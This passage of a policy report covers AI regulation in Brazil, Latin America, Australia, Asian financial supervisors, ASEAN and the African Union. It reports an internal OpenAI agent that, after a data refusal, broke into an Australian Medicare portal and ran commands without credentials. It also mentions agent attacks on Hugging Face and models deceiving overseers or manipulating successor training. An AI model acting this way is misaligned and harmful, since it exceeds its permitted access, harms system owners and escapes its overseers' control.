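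An earlier wording of the ban covered only autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, have unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or breach international humanitarian law. It appears in comments by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a coalition of digital-rights groups, on a preliminary draft. The Senate's text dropped those qualifications, which on paper widened the ban.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

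The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025. Stones Law's *Brazil Senate Advances Discussions on Bill to Regulate AI Use* (2025) explains that the Chamber first assigned it to six standing committees, and that the Chamber's rules require a special committee when a bill is assigned to more than three. The Chamber's president set one up on 29 April.

Its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, planned in August 2025 to keep the Senate's risk classification and add tax rules and incentives for data centres, according to Tele.Síntese's *Relator do PL da IA quer incorporar o ReData e votar texto* (2025). In May 2026, however, he said he would remove the classification and let regulators decide what is high-risk. Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas* quotes his reasoning that a new technology may be high-risk when it first appears, but less so after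 people have tested it and brought it under control.

That is true of many products, but the Senate had already dealt with it. Gomes left the high-risk list open so that regulators could update it without a new law. If the list were removed, no use would count as high-risk until a regulator acted.

Deleting the section on high risk could also weaken the rules on general-purpose AI, perhaps by accident, because Article 29 tells developers to assess their systems using that section's criteria. If Ribeiro deletes the section and leaves Article 29 unchanged, developers will have to look for systemic risk without any criteria for finding it. A careful redraft could avoid this, and could even let regulators set a test based on capability, but Ribeiro has given no sign in his reported remarks that he plans one.

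Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants changes in the opposite direction. Its comments on the risk classification, which predate Ribeiro's new plan, mainly concern surveillance. The Senate's text bans live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations, finding missing people and recapturing fugitives. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) objects that these exceptions would legalise much of what the police already do and leave it in a "limbo normativo" (regulatory limbo), since the bill does not specify which risk level or safeguards apply. The coalition wants a complete ban on using such systems for public security. It also wants to delete the words that limit some other bans to systems built for a harmful purpose.

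This last change would matter for general-purpose AI. Developers rarely build a chatbot to manipulate people, so a ban that depends on purpose seldom applies to them, but one that depended on what the system does might.

On 28 May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, expected the report on 9 June and a vote before the end of the year. He opposed those who wanted to wait until 2027, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta; expectativa é apresentar o relatório*. The report was still unfinished on 9 June, and Motta ruled out a vote that week. TNOnline's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* reports that Ribeiro wanted to agree the text with senators first, because the bill has to go back to the Senate if deputies change it. With a general election due in October, the missed date put the timetable in doubt.

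### Peru, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and El Salvador

Peru passed a short law promoting AI in July 2023 and a detailed regulation in 2025, the first binding general AI rules in Latin America to take effect. They prohibit some uses and place duties on high-risk ones. Their closest provision to catastrophic risk is a ban on autonomous weapons, which the Brazilian bill also includes.

In May 2024, Chile's government introduced a bill with European-style risk tiers. Colombia's government introduced a tiered bill in 2025, and Mexico's governing party, Morena, has backed a "traffic light" system for classifying risks. None of these texts has a compute threshold, a rule on loss of control or a category for models with dangerous capabilities.

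El Salvador's 2025 law instead promotes AI and creates a national AI agency, with the aim of attracting developers. It fails the same test, but its drafters hardly used the AI Act as a model, so copying only half of the Act can't be the reason.

### Which European text did the drafters copy?

Timing is one possible explanation for the omission. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had risk tiers but no chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators added that chapter later, and the final Act entered into force in August 2024. A country that based its bill on the 2021 proposal would therefore have had no such chapter to copy.

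This fits well with the origins of Brazil's bill, PL 2338. The Senate thought an earlier bill was moving too fast and was not robust enough, so it asked a committee of jurists to write a replacement. The committee worked through 2022 under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, according to The Brazilian Report. Covington & Burling's *Brazil's Senate Committee Publishes AI Report and Draft AI Law* (2023) describes the committee's research into how OECD countries were regulating AI or planned to. The committee presented a report of more than 900 pages on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pro-Música Brasil (2024), which represents the recording industry, told senators that the 2021 version of the EU's AI Act had inspired PL 2338.

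The jurists did consider large-scale risk. The Brazilian Senate's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), as Pacheco introduced it, included "riscos sistêmicos" (systemic risks) in its general principles. The corresponding principle in the version the Senate passed refers only to "risks and damages".

But timing does not explain the final text, because the duties based on systemic risk were added late. DataGuidance lists them among the changes in a report that came out shortly before the committee's vote on 5 December 2024. The AI Act had been in force for months by then, so the senators could have copied its compute threshold and testing rules.

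Brazil's bill seems to draw on an intermediate version of the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. That version included an article on "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Article 30 of the Brazilian bill follows that article too closely for the overlap to be a coincidence. Both articles require developers to document the risks that remain after development, use only properly governed data and reduce energy use. Both apply whether a developer supplies the model on its own or inside a product, and whether or not the model is open source.

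Brazil's drafters kept the duty to save energy from the European Parliament's article but left out its requirement for suitable levels of "predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity", which developers had to check by methods such as evaluation with independent experts. Corrigibility means that people can correct a system, so this requirement was the part of the article that came closest to addressing loss of control. Gomes's report gives no reason for the omission. The drafters may have found the terms too vague to enforce, which would be a fair objection.

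Timing is an even weaker explanation for the other countries. The European Parliament had approved the final AI Act two months before Chile introduced its bill, and Peru's regulation and Colombia's bill came a year or more later. Their drafters could have read the chapter on models but did not use it. Some may have relied on older drafts of the Act or on each other's texts, but if so, nobody thought the missing chapter important enough to add.

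### Leverage, lobbying and demand

Legislators may instead have thought it pointless to regulate companies in California or Hangzhou. This is plausible for a market as small as El Salvador, where regulation could lead a company to withdraw its service without making anyone safer.

The argument that a country could not enforce such rules against foreign developers is less convincing for Brazil, which has more than 200 million people. In August 2024, while the Senate was working on the bill, a Supreme Court judge blocked the social network X nationwide for defying court orders. X complied, paid its fines and was back within six weeks. The Senate's text also implies that Brazil has some leverage, since nearly all the developers that Article 30 would cover are foreign, and senators would have had little reason to write duties they thought unenforceable.

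The leverage argument is partly right. Brazil can block a service, but it can't easily inspect a model before release or stop people from downloading one whose weights are already public. The power to block services is better suited to enforcing rules about products on the Brazilian market than rules about what foreign labs do internally.

Lobbying affected the bill. Brasil de Fato blames technology companies, the National Confederation of Industry and right-wing opposition for the committee's failure to vote earlier. In the last weeks, the companies' allies proposed four amendments to limit the duties on general-purpose AI to systems that the bill already classed as high-risk, which would have tied the duties to particular uses. Gomes rejected all four, saying the text made clear that the duties applied to systems with systemic risk.

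They had more success with social media. Gomes agreed to remove internet platforms' AI systems from the high-risk list, partly because he found the entry too generic and partly to protect freedom of expression. Most of the other disputes in his report are about copyright, workers' rights and the powers of regulators.

No organised group seems to have pressed senators for evaluations of biological or cyber capabilities. Businesses wanted fewer duties, musicians wanted to be paid for training data, and the best-organised critics, such as Coalizão Direitos na Rede, wanted stronger protection from police surveillance. The duties on systemic risk that senators did include use the same language of fundamental rights as everyone else. This is an inference from the amendments and submissions, which would not show a private conversation with a minister. But unlike the other explanations, a lack of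 pressure accounts for why the senators defended their chapter on models against industry and never gave it a test for dangerous capabilities.

### An institute for a country that imports its models

CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign-policy think tank, and ITS-Rio, which studies technology and society, want Brazil to create an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute so that the country can build expertise without waiting for the law. The institute would do technical work and advise the government, but it would have no power to regulate. It would also help Brazil benefit from AI.

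The proposal adapts the British and American idea of an AI safety institute to a country that mostly uses models built elsewhere, and it plays down existential threats. There are practical reasons for this. An institute in Brasília would have no automatic access to unreleased models and could do little about a system that escaped control inside a foreign company, but it could do a lot about a model that gives Brazilian patients bad advice in Portuguese. It would also need funding from politicians who, judging by the debate on PL 2338, think about AI in terms of rights, jobs and industry.

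The argument is weaker for misuse. An institute would need specialists, secure facilities and a mandate, but not the developer's permission, to test whether a freely downloadable model helps with cyberattacks or pathogens and whether it refuses such requests as reliably in Portuguese as in English. If the founders treat every severe risk as a remote existential one, they could leave out tests that a country in Brazil's position can run.

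For now, the institute has neither a budget nor a legal mandate. The Senate's bill would not create it, but it provides for a Committee of Experts and Scientists on Artificial Intelligence. In the version that Gomes sent to the Senate's committee, this body would guide and supervise the development and use of AI on technical and scientific matters. The bill leaves the details to later regulation, so the government could in principle ask the experts to examine dangerous capabilities.

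## How did the incidents and warnings of 2026 change policy in Australia and among Asian regulators?

Hardly anyone in Brazil asked legislators for rules on dangerous AI capabilities, but Australia's prime minister promised such rules in November 2026. His government had shelved an earlier set less than a year before. Between those two decisions, an AI agent built by OpenAI broke into a government health website.

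As of early December 2026, none of the promised rules on frontier models is law, and the government has not published a draft bill. The breach gave the plans urgency and much of their content, but the government was already moving towards regulation.

### Ten guardrails, then an institute

In September 2024 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) opened a four-week consultation on ten mandatory guardrails, including testing and human oversight, for AI in high-risk settings. The proposal also applied the guardrails to general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee every use of such a model.

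The Australian government dropped the idea of mandatory AI guardrails in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. Johnson (2025) reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that this was what business wanted. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, relies mainly on existing law to deal with AI and leaves each regulator to handle the harms in its own field. It also promises that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation is needed.

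Experts disagreed about the plan. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* quotes Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School, who welcomed the plan's approach of looking for gaps in the law before filling them. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared this approach to regulating drones with road rules. Her objection concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as producing text, and events the following June gave it considerable support.

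Australia got an AI Safety Institute instead of the guardrails. Ministers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) had announced it a week before the plan, during National AI Week. The institute studies "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how companies build them, and "downstream" harms to the people affected. According to the department's *AI safety science*, it has its own specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and CSIRO, its national science agency. An internal briefing that the department (2026) later disclosed set 30 April 2026 as the start date for in-house testing of frontier AI.

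The institute can advise regulators but has no statutory powers, so a developer can refuse its requests. It is also small, with a budget of A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.4 million a year, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Singapore's institute gets around A$11 million a year, and Britain allocated around A$460 million to its institute in a single spending review.

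### The breach

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's code and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back.

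The incident happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates it to 18 June, the date in California at the time.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government agreed that the effects were minor, and the portal was an old system separate from Medicare's main ones. A Reuters report in TimesLIVE described the Medicare breach as one of at least four on Australian government sites. But Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the agent's visits to three other sites appeared "entirely normal" and had reached only public information.

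The breach was a modest loss-of-control event. OpenAI's staff had lost track of what the agent was doing, but nothing suggests that they could not have stopped it if they had been watching. The agent had an ordinary task and no instruction to attack anyone, but when it met a refusal, it worked around it. The same behavior would be much more dangerous in a more capable agent, or on a network that controls something more important than statistics.

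### Ninety-two days

The government learned about the breach very late, and the delay shaped its response more than the damage did.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

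The 54 days are an upper limit because OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and possibly earlier. The team found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI had begun reviewing its models' misbehaviour after a much larger incident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without that attack, Australia might never have heard about the incident there.

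OpenAI sent its email to an address where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Staff check the inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to understand such incidents, did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

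A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. A 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. The 24-hour limit in South Korea's draft notice would have required the report two days earlier still. The longest delay came before anyone noticed the breach, and a deadline that starts on discovery does not shorten that period. Such a deadline may even favour a careless company over one that looks hard for its own failures.

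Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who announced the breach from New York on 24 September Australian time, said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### What the government has promised

A taskforce led by the prime minister's department carried out a rapid review. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and announced its plans for frontier AI. It has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

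Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
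- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". Information Age reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The institute, an advisory body in 2025, would therefore gain access to models through the regulator's legal powers.

These would be duties on frontier models in the full sense, because they would apply whatever people use a model for. The words "throughout development" matter because the agent that breached the portal was not a product on the Australian market, so a law limited to products would not have covered it. Brazil's bill, for example, exempts most research and testing before release.

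The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". A company can't tell from this description whether the law applies to it. Piper Alderman points out that ministers have not said whether the test will use compute, capability, revenue or something else. They also have not said what counts as a serious risk or an incident, or what "rapidly" means.

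Evaluators' access to AI labs will also be difficult to settle. A parliamentary committee on AI, whose final report came out shortly before 2 December, wants evaluators to work inside the labs with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee suggests that labs training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of safety institutes. This seems the only practical arrangement for an institute the size of Australia's, but Australia would then depend on British or American testers and on what they agree to share.

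Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier AI supply chain and attracts model training to its territory (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). The government also thinks that hosting training would bring it more "access and influence". It might, but a country competing for a company's data centres also has a reason to regulate that company less strictly.

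The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked who will do the testing under the plan. It wants the government to set capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. The committee recommends more money for the institute.

### An offence without an intruder

The review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This recommendation goes further than any of the laws in Asia or Latin America discussed above.

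The idea addresses a gap in hacking laws, which generally punish a person who knowingly gains access without permission. An agent is not a person, and OpenAI says it did not intend the breach. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law, he did not answer directly. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Reuters that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking".

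Australia already uses this kind of offence against foreign bribery. A company can be guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it. If a similar offence covered AI, prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions, such as whether it had restricted an agent's internet access or monitored what the agent did online. They would not have to prove what a model "intended" or that a manager knew about the attack.

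Vietnam's law forbids people to disable human control but does not make clear who is at fault when an AI agent disables it unprompted. Under the Australian proposal, the developer could be at fault.

However, "reasonable steps" has little settled meaning in a field where developers themselves call their measures of loss of control exploratory. A prosecutor would also need the company's internal records, and a company that expects prosecution has less reason to report. To address the last problem, the review recommended exploring limits on how authorities may use what companies disclose about incidents and vulnerabilities. The committee wants regulators to remain free to investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they find. This is a sensible compromise, provided that regulators can get information without relying on company disclosures.

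### What exists in December 2026

Some reports overstated how far the plans had progressed. For example, So's article says the government "has established" the regulator, but ministers had only proposed one.

| Measure | Status | Covers dangerous model capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Operating, with advisory functions only | Yes, but cannot compel developers |
| Six duties on frontier companies | Announced; no public draft | Yes, if the bill keeps them |
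| AI safety regulator | Announced; no public draft | Yes, if the bill keeps it |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Under consideration | Possibly, after harm has occurred |
| The committee's 46 recommendations | Advice to the government | Yes |
| Digital Duty of Care Act | Passed on 25 November | Not its purpose |
| Transparency rules for automated decisions | Enacted; start on 10 December | No |

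The government expects to give more details of its AI standards by the end of 2026 and to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

The Digital Duty of Care Act is an online safety law that could easily be mistaken for the promised AI law. WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law* explains that the Act requires online services, including AI chatbots, to protect Australians from seriously harmful material and conduct, with penalties of up to 5% of global revenue. The Act has already passed, but the duties that would have applied to the Medicare agent have only been announced.

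Albanese called Australia a "first mover", which may turn out to be right about the criminal offence. But the EU, California and South Korea already have laws on frontier models, and most of the six duties have a close equivalent in the European or Californian rules.

### How much did the breach cause?

The dates don't fit a simple sequence in which a government ignores a risk, suffers an incident and then regulates.

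Albanese's government was talking about tougher rules well before it knew of the breach. By early July Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, had given a speech warning that AI systems were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". He wanted to act while that behaviour was still confined to the laboratory. According to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a summary on the independent MP's website, he indicated that the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement. He distinguished everyday harms from frontier risks that could create entirely new kinds of harm.

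Later that month, in a speech at the University of Sydney titled *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese announced mandatory Australian standards for AI, a new Office of AI in his department and legislation early in 2027. *Australian AI Update*, by the law firm White & Case, took this to mean that the government now accepted the need for AI-specific regulation. The parliamentary inquiry also predates the disclosure. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes the inquiry's remit as broad, including national security and cyber security, but focused on innovation, productivity and jobs. Reuters counted two other federal inquiries and two state inquiries under way when the news broke.

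So the breach did not produce the bill, but its effect is easier to see in what the bill is supposed to contain. Albanese's July speech dealt at length with data centres' use of power and water and with artists' control over their work. It mentioned national security but did not propose testing models, reporting incidents or publishing safety frameworks. He said it was not the government's goal to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk". By November, the same standards were to include all six duties.

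The committee sent the prime minister a letter of early advice on 12 October, less than three weeks after he disclosed the breach, and each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in that letter. The committee's brief was general, but the breach gave it a specific and urgent reason to write about frontier models.

The breach influenced some duties more than others. Rapid notification addresses the 29 days for which OpenAI kept quiet, and the "failure to prevent" offence addresses the lack of anyone to charge. It seems unlikely that either would have received the same attention without the Medicare case. Charlton's July remarks suggest that something like independent evaluation and published frameworks might have come anyway. Both were standard ideas in other countries' laws, and Australia had already built an institute that could do the testing.

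Other events pushed in the same direction, so the effect of this one is harder to isolate. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into systems elsewhere. On 27 October the Signals Directorate called AI an "unprecedented" threat and reported more than 4,400 warnings of potentially malicious activity over the past year, up 80%, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. Domestic politics also contributed. Albanese said AI companies would lack community support without "social licence", and pointed to the American midterm elections, in which data centres had been an issue.

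The government also had less reason to fear Washington's reaction because its ban on social media for under-16s had already annoyed the Trump administration. Henry Fraser, who researches technology law at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the government either didn't expect an American backlash or had decided that local concern about these risks mattered more. A country that hadn't already clashed with Washington might have responded to the same breach with only a formal complaint.

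Without the intrusion, Australia would therefore most likely have had an AI bill in 2027 with weaker or vaguer provisions on frontier models, and perhaps none on incidents. The difference is still substantial for an intrusion that exposed aggregate statistics and some file names.

### The faster route through supervisors

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it withheld the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. Governments took this as a warning, and could see the problem before any disaster such as a bank failure. If one company had such a model, others would soon have one too, and some of their users would be criminals.

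The cyber and financial authorities of Singapore, Hong Kong, India and Australia did not need an AI law to respond. They already had powers over the institutions at risk, under rules older than Mythos:

- The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore can give binding directions to the owners of critical computer systems, such as those behind power and water supplies.
- The Monetary Authority of Singapore requires financial institutions to report a severe IT incident within an hour of discovering it.
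- The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has a testing programme in which banks face simulated attacks modelled on current threats.
- The Reserve Bank of India told banks in 2016 to report unusual cyber incidents within two to six hours.
- The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, allows 72 hours for a material security incident.
- The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which licenses financial firms, won a court ruling in 2022 that a firm had breached its obligations by managing cyber risk badly.

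Suppose a new model finds a flaw in payment software that forty banks share. A bank supervisor can ask all forty which systems run the software, set a deadline for repairs and inspect any bank that misses it. The banks have to answer because their licences depend on it. The supervisor needs only to believe that the banks are exposed, and doesn't have to decide whether the model counts as frontier AI, how much compute went into it or whether a billion dollars is at stake.

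In October, Australian authorities showed how quickly they can act before new AI legislation is in place. Security researchers used an OpenAI model to find critical flaws in a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Agencies took several government websites offline and urgently patched them, while the AI legislation that Albanese had announced in July was still months from parliament.

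An Australian bank must tell its supervisor about a serious intrusion into its systems within three days. OpenAI took 29 days to send an email after documenting its agent's breach, and no supervisor was responsible for asking about the delay.

The main limit of this route is that a supervisor has power over the likely victims of a model but seldom over its developer. The Monetary Authority of Singapore can make a bank harder to attack by requiring it to repair its software, but it cannot use a banking licence to stop a laboratory in San Francisco from releasing a model or to make that model less capable.

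A supervisor can also act only within its own field. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a central bank might reasonably ask lenders to plan for another pandemic, but it would have no authority to test the model or require the developer to remove that ability. Australia's Home Affairs department coordinates a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, but the group's existence doesn't oblige developers to share information with it.

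Loss of control falls partly within the remit. The Signals Directorate noted in its October report that new threats had emerged from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", so a cyber agency had taken up misbehaving agents because they break into systems. It could not take up an agent that deceived its developer's staff without touching anyone else's network. In Anthropic's near-term scenario, where a model manipulates the training of its successor, there would be no intrusion to report and no supervised institution to contact.

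Legislation is slow, but it can cover risks that have not yet produced an incident. The Medicare breach had nothing to do with biology, but the second of the six duties would make companies manage "serious risks" of any kind, which a regulator could read to include help with weapons. The drafters have not yet defined the phrase. If they define it with the Medicare portal in mind, Australia will get a good law on rogue agents and cyber intrusions, but its institute will still have to rely on developers to answer questions about pathogens voluntarily.

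## What do governments and regional bodies do without binding rules?

Most governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Gulf have no law aimed at dangerous AI models and, unlike Australia, have not promised one. Many have still signed warnings about such models. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU adopted the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

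Six months later, ministers in Seoul issued a more specific statement. It describes models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves. The governments promised to work on thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without any thresholds.

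Concern about catastrophic risk has therefore been part of these governments' diplomacy for three years, but it is less prominent in the documents their regional organisations write for use within their regions.

### ASEAN puts the risk in the future

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has published two guides on AI. The first (ASEAN, 2024) is a voluntary guide for organisations that use "traditional AI", such as systems that predict or classify, in commercial settings. It suggests that organisations match the level of human supervision to the risk of each use. It also lists six risks of generative AI, including disinformation, fraud, bias and breaches of privacy, but none of the six is catastrophic.

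The second guide, on generative AI, is much more direct. ASEAN (2025) included a page headed "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", which covers three concerns:

- Malicious users could obtain information about "CBRNE" weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive), or use AI to carry out effective cyberattacks.
- Experts disagree about "when and whether AI could become fully autonomous and independent of human constraint".
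- In the longer term, self-improving agents working without oversight could pursue goals that harm people.

The guide includes misuse and loss of control. It also includes "systemic risk", but with a different meaning from the EU's term. The guide's examples of systemic risk are effects on jobs, privacy, energy use and water.

The guide gives two weak reasons for leaving all this to the future. The first is that frontier risks are "not widespread in ASEAN at this time", but a catastrophe that starts elsewhere could still affect the region. An engineered pathogen released on another continent would reach Bangkok or Manila whether or not anyone there used the model that helped to make it. The second concerns the risk of losing control of AI, where the guide reports a broad consensus that "current technology does not have the capability to pose such risks". That was a fair summary in January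 2025. OpenAI's agents have since broken into an Australian government portal and into Hugging Face. Neither case shows an AI free of all human constraint, but they make the same assessment hard to justify today.

The recommendations include incident reporting, testing and safety research. They are ideas for ASEAN to explore as a region, and the guide explicitly leaves out recommendations to national governments. For example, it discusses biological weapons on page 17 but gives Thailand's health ministry no task. Member states can choose whether to adopt the recommendations (Juwita, 2025, *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*).

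### The African Union leaves it to diplomats

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is a development plan. It aims to bring AI into farming, health care and schools, and most of the risks it lists are social harms or harms from deploying AI, such as bias, job losses and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

The strategy discusses existential risk in its chapter on global governance, where it recommends that the African Union (AU) Commission lead Africa's participation in debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". This makes existential risk a subject for diplomats to discuss abroad, without requiring any ministry to prepare for it.

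The chapter on safety and security describes safe and secure AI as systems that intruders can't enter and that don't leak data. It groups the threats from generative AI into digital risks (such as cyberattacks and fraud), risks to political systems, and physical risks from the use of AI in infrastructure and the military. Little of the chapter concerns catastrophic risk, and it does not mention biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control.

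The strategy takes its list of threats from a 2023 British government paper, which it cites. That paper also warned that generative AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The African drafters kept fraud, fake media and threats to infrastructure but left out the weapons warning. Latin American legislators were similarly selective when they kept the EU's risk tiers but dropped its chapter on models. The African drafters may have given priority to harms that Africans already experience.

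Other parts of the strategy come closer to catastrophic risk. It cites a 2021 resolution by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which calls on states to maintain human control over AI and make that control a human rights principle. It also warns that military AI could wrongly predict a conflict, leading each side to raise its guard in response to the other. A war that began this way could kill a great many people even if nobody used the AI maliciously and it followed its instructions.

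The strategy's boldest proposal is an independent regional AI Ethics Board, which would review applications from research groups seeking to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. Read literally, this would mean review before development, which is more than South Korea's law requires. But the strategy gives laboratories in California no reason to apply, and the AU has no power to compel them.

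The strategy also calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security, a centre of excellence, and African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks. It sets aside 2025 and 2026 for building institutions and raising money, with a review in 2027 and the core projects starting in 2028. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that the AU has already acted on one item by appointing an advisory group on AI's effects on peace, security and governance. They welcome the strategy but think it includes too few technical safety measures.

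### A network with an office in Kuala Lumpur

ASEAN has gone further than the AU in one respect, by agreeing to set up a regional body with "AI safety" in its name. Its leaders adopted the declaration creating the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) on 26 October 2025.

The ASEAN AI Safety Network's broad mandate covers best practices, training, research and cooperation with outside partners, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). Gonzalez explains in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* that the network supports ASEAN's senior digital officials and their working group on AI governance. These officials in turn assist ministers. The network is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*, so it can't order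 a developer to hand over a model or a test result.

All ASEAN member states are supposed to take part in the AI Safety Network. Digital Policy Alert lists ten, leaving out Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN on the day of the declaration. The declaration set no budget, and no budget figure seems to have become public since. It left the funding model and operating framework to ministers, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

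The network's visible work so far has been setting itself up. Digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026), and Malaysia is to host the permanent secretariat. The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network* gave early 2026 as the expected opening date. The network does not appear to have published a model test, an incident report or a common evaluation method.

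ASEAN's rhetoric is stronger than this. In *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, claimed a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans" (Kao, 2025). Taken literally, his words would commit the region to opposing superhuman AI, but nothing in the network's published aims would help to prevent it.

The gap is largely because ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus, so any text has to suit Singapore, which has its own institute for testing models, as well as Laos and Myanmar. In *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) accept this and advise members to harmonise their approaches instead of seeking uniform rules. But they also want members to cooperate on catastrophic risk management, which is not among the aims the business council lists.

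The AU can in principle act without every member's agreement, because its founding treaty allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Its strategy is correspondingly more ambitious, with fifteen action areas and several new bodies. ASEAN's members have agreed on much less, but one of them volunteered to host and lead what they did agree on. Neither organisation can force its members to carry out its plans, and the AU strategy gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for doing so.

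The Malaysian secretariat could do more with its mandate without a new declaration. The partners of the working group it supports already include the United States, China, Microsoft and Google, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a Singapore government page. The secretariat could ask the companies for the results of their biological and cyber evaluations and circulate them to all members. The companies might refuse, but most of these countries currently have nobody responsible for requesting the results.

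### The institute network and Kenya's seat

The more technical form of cooperation is a network of AI safety institutes. Governments agreed on the idea in Seoul in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

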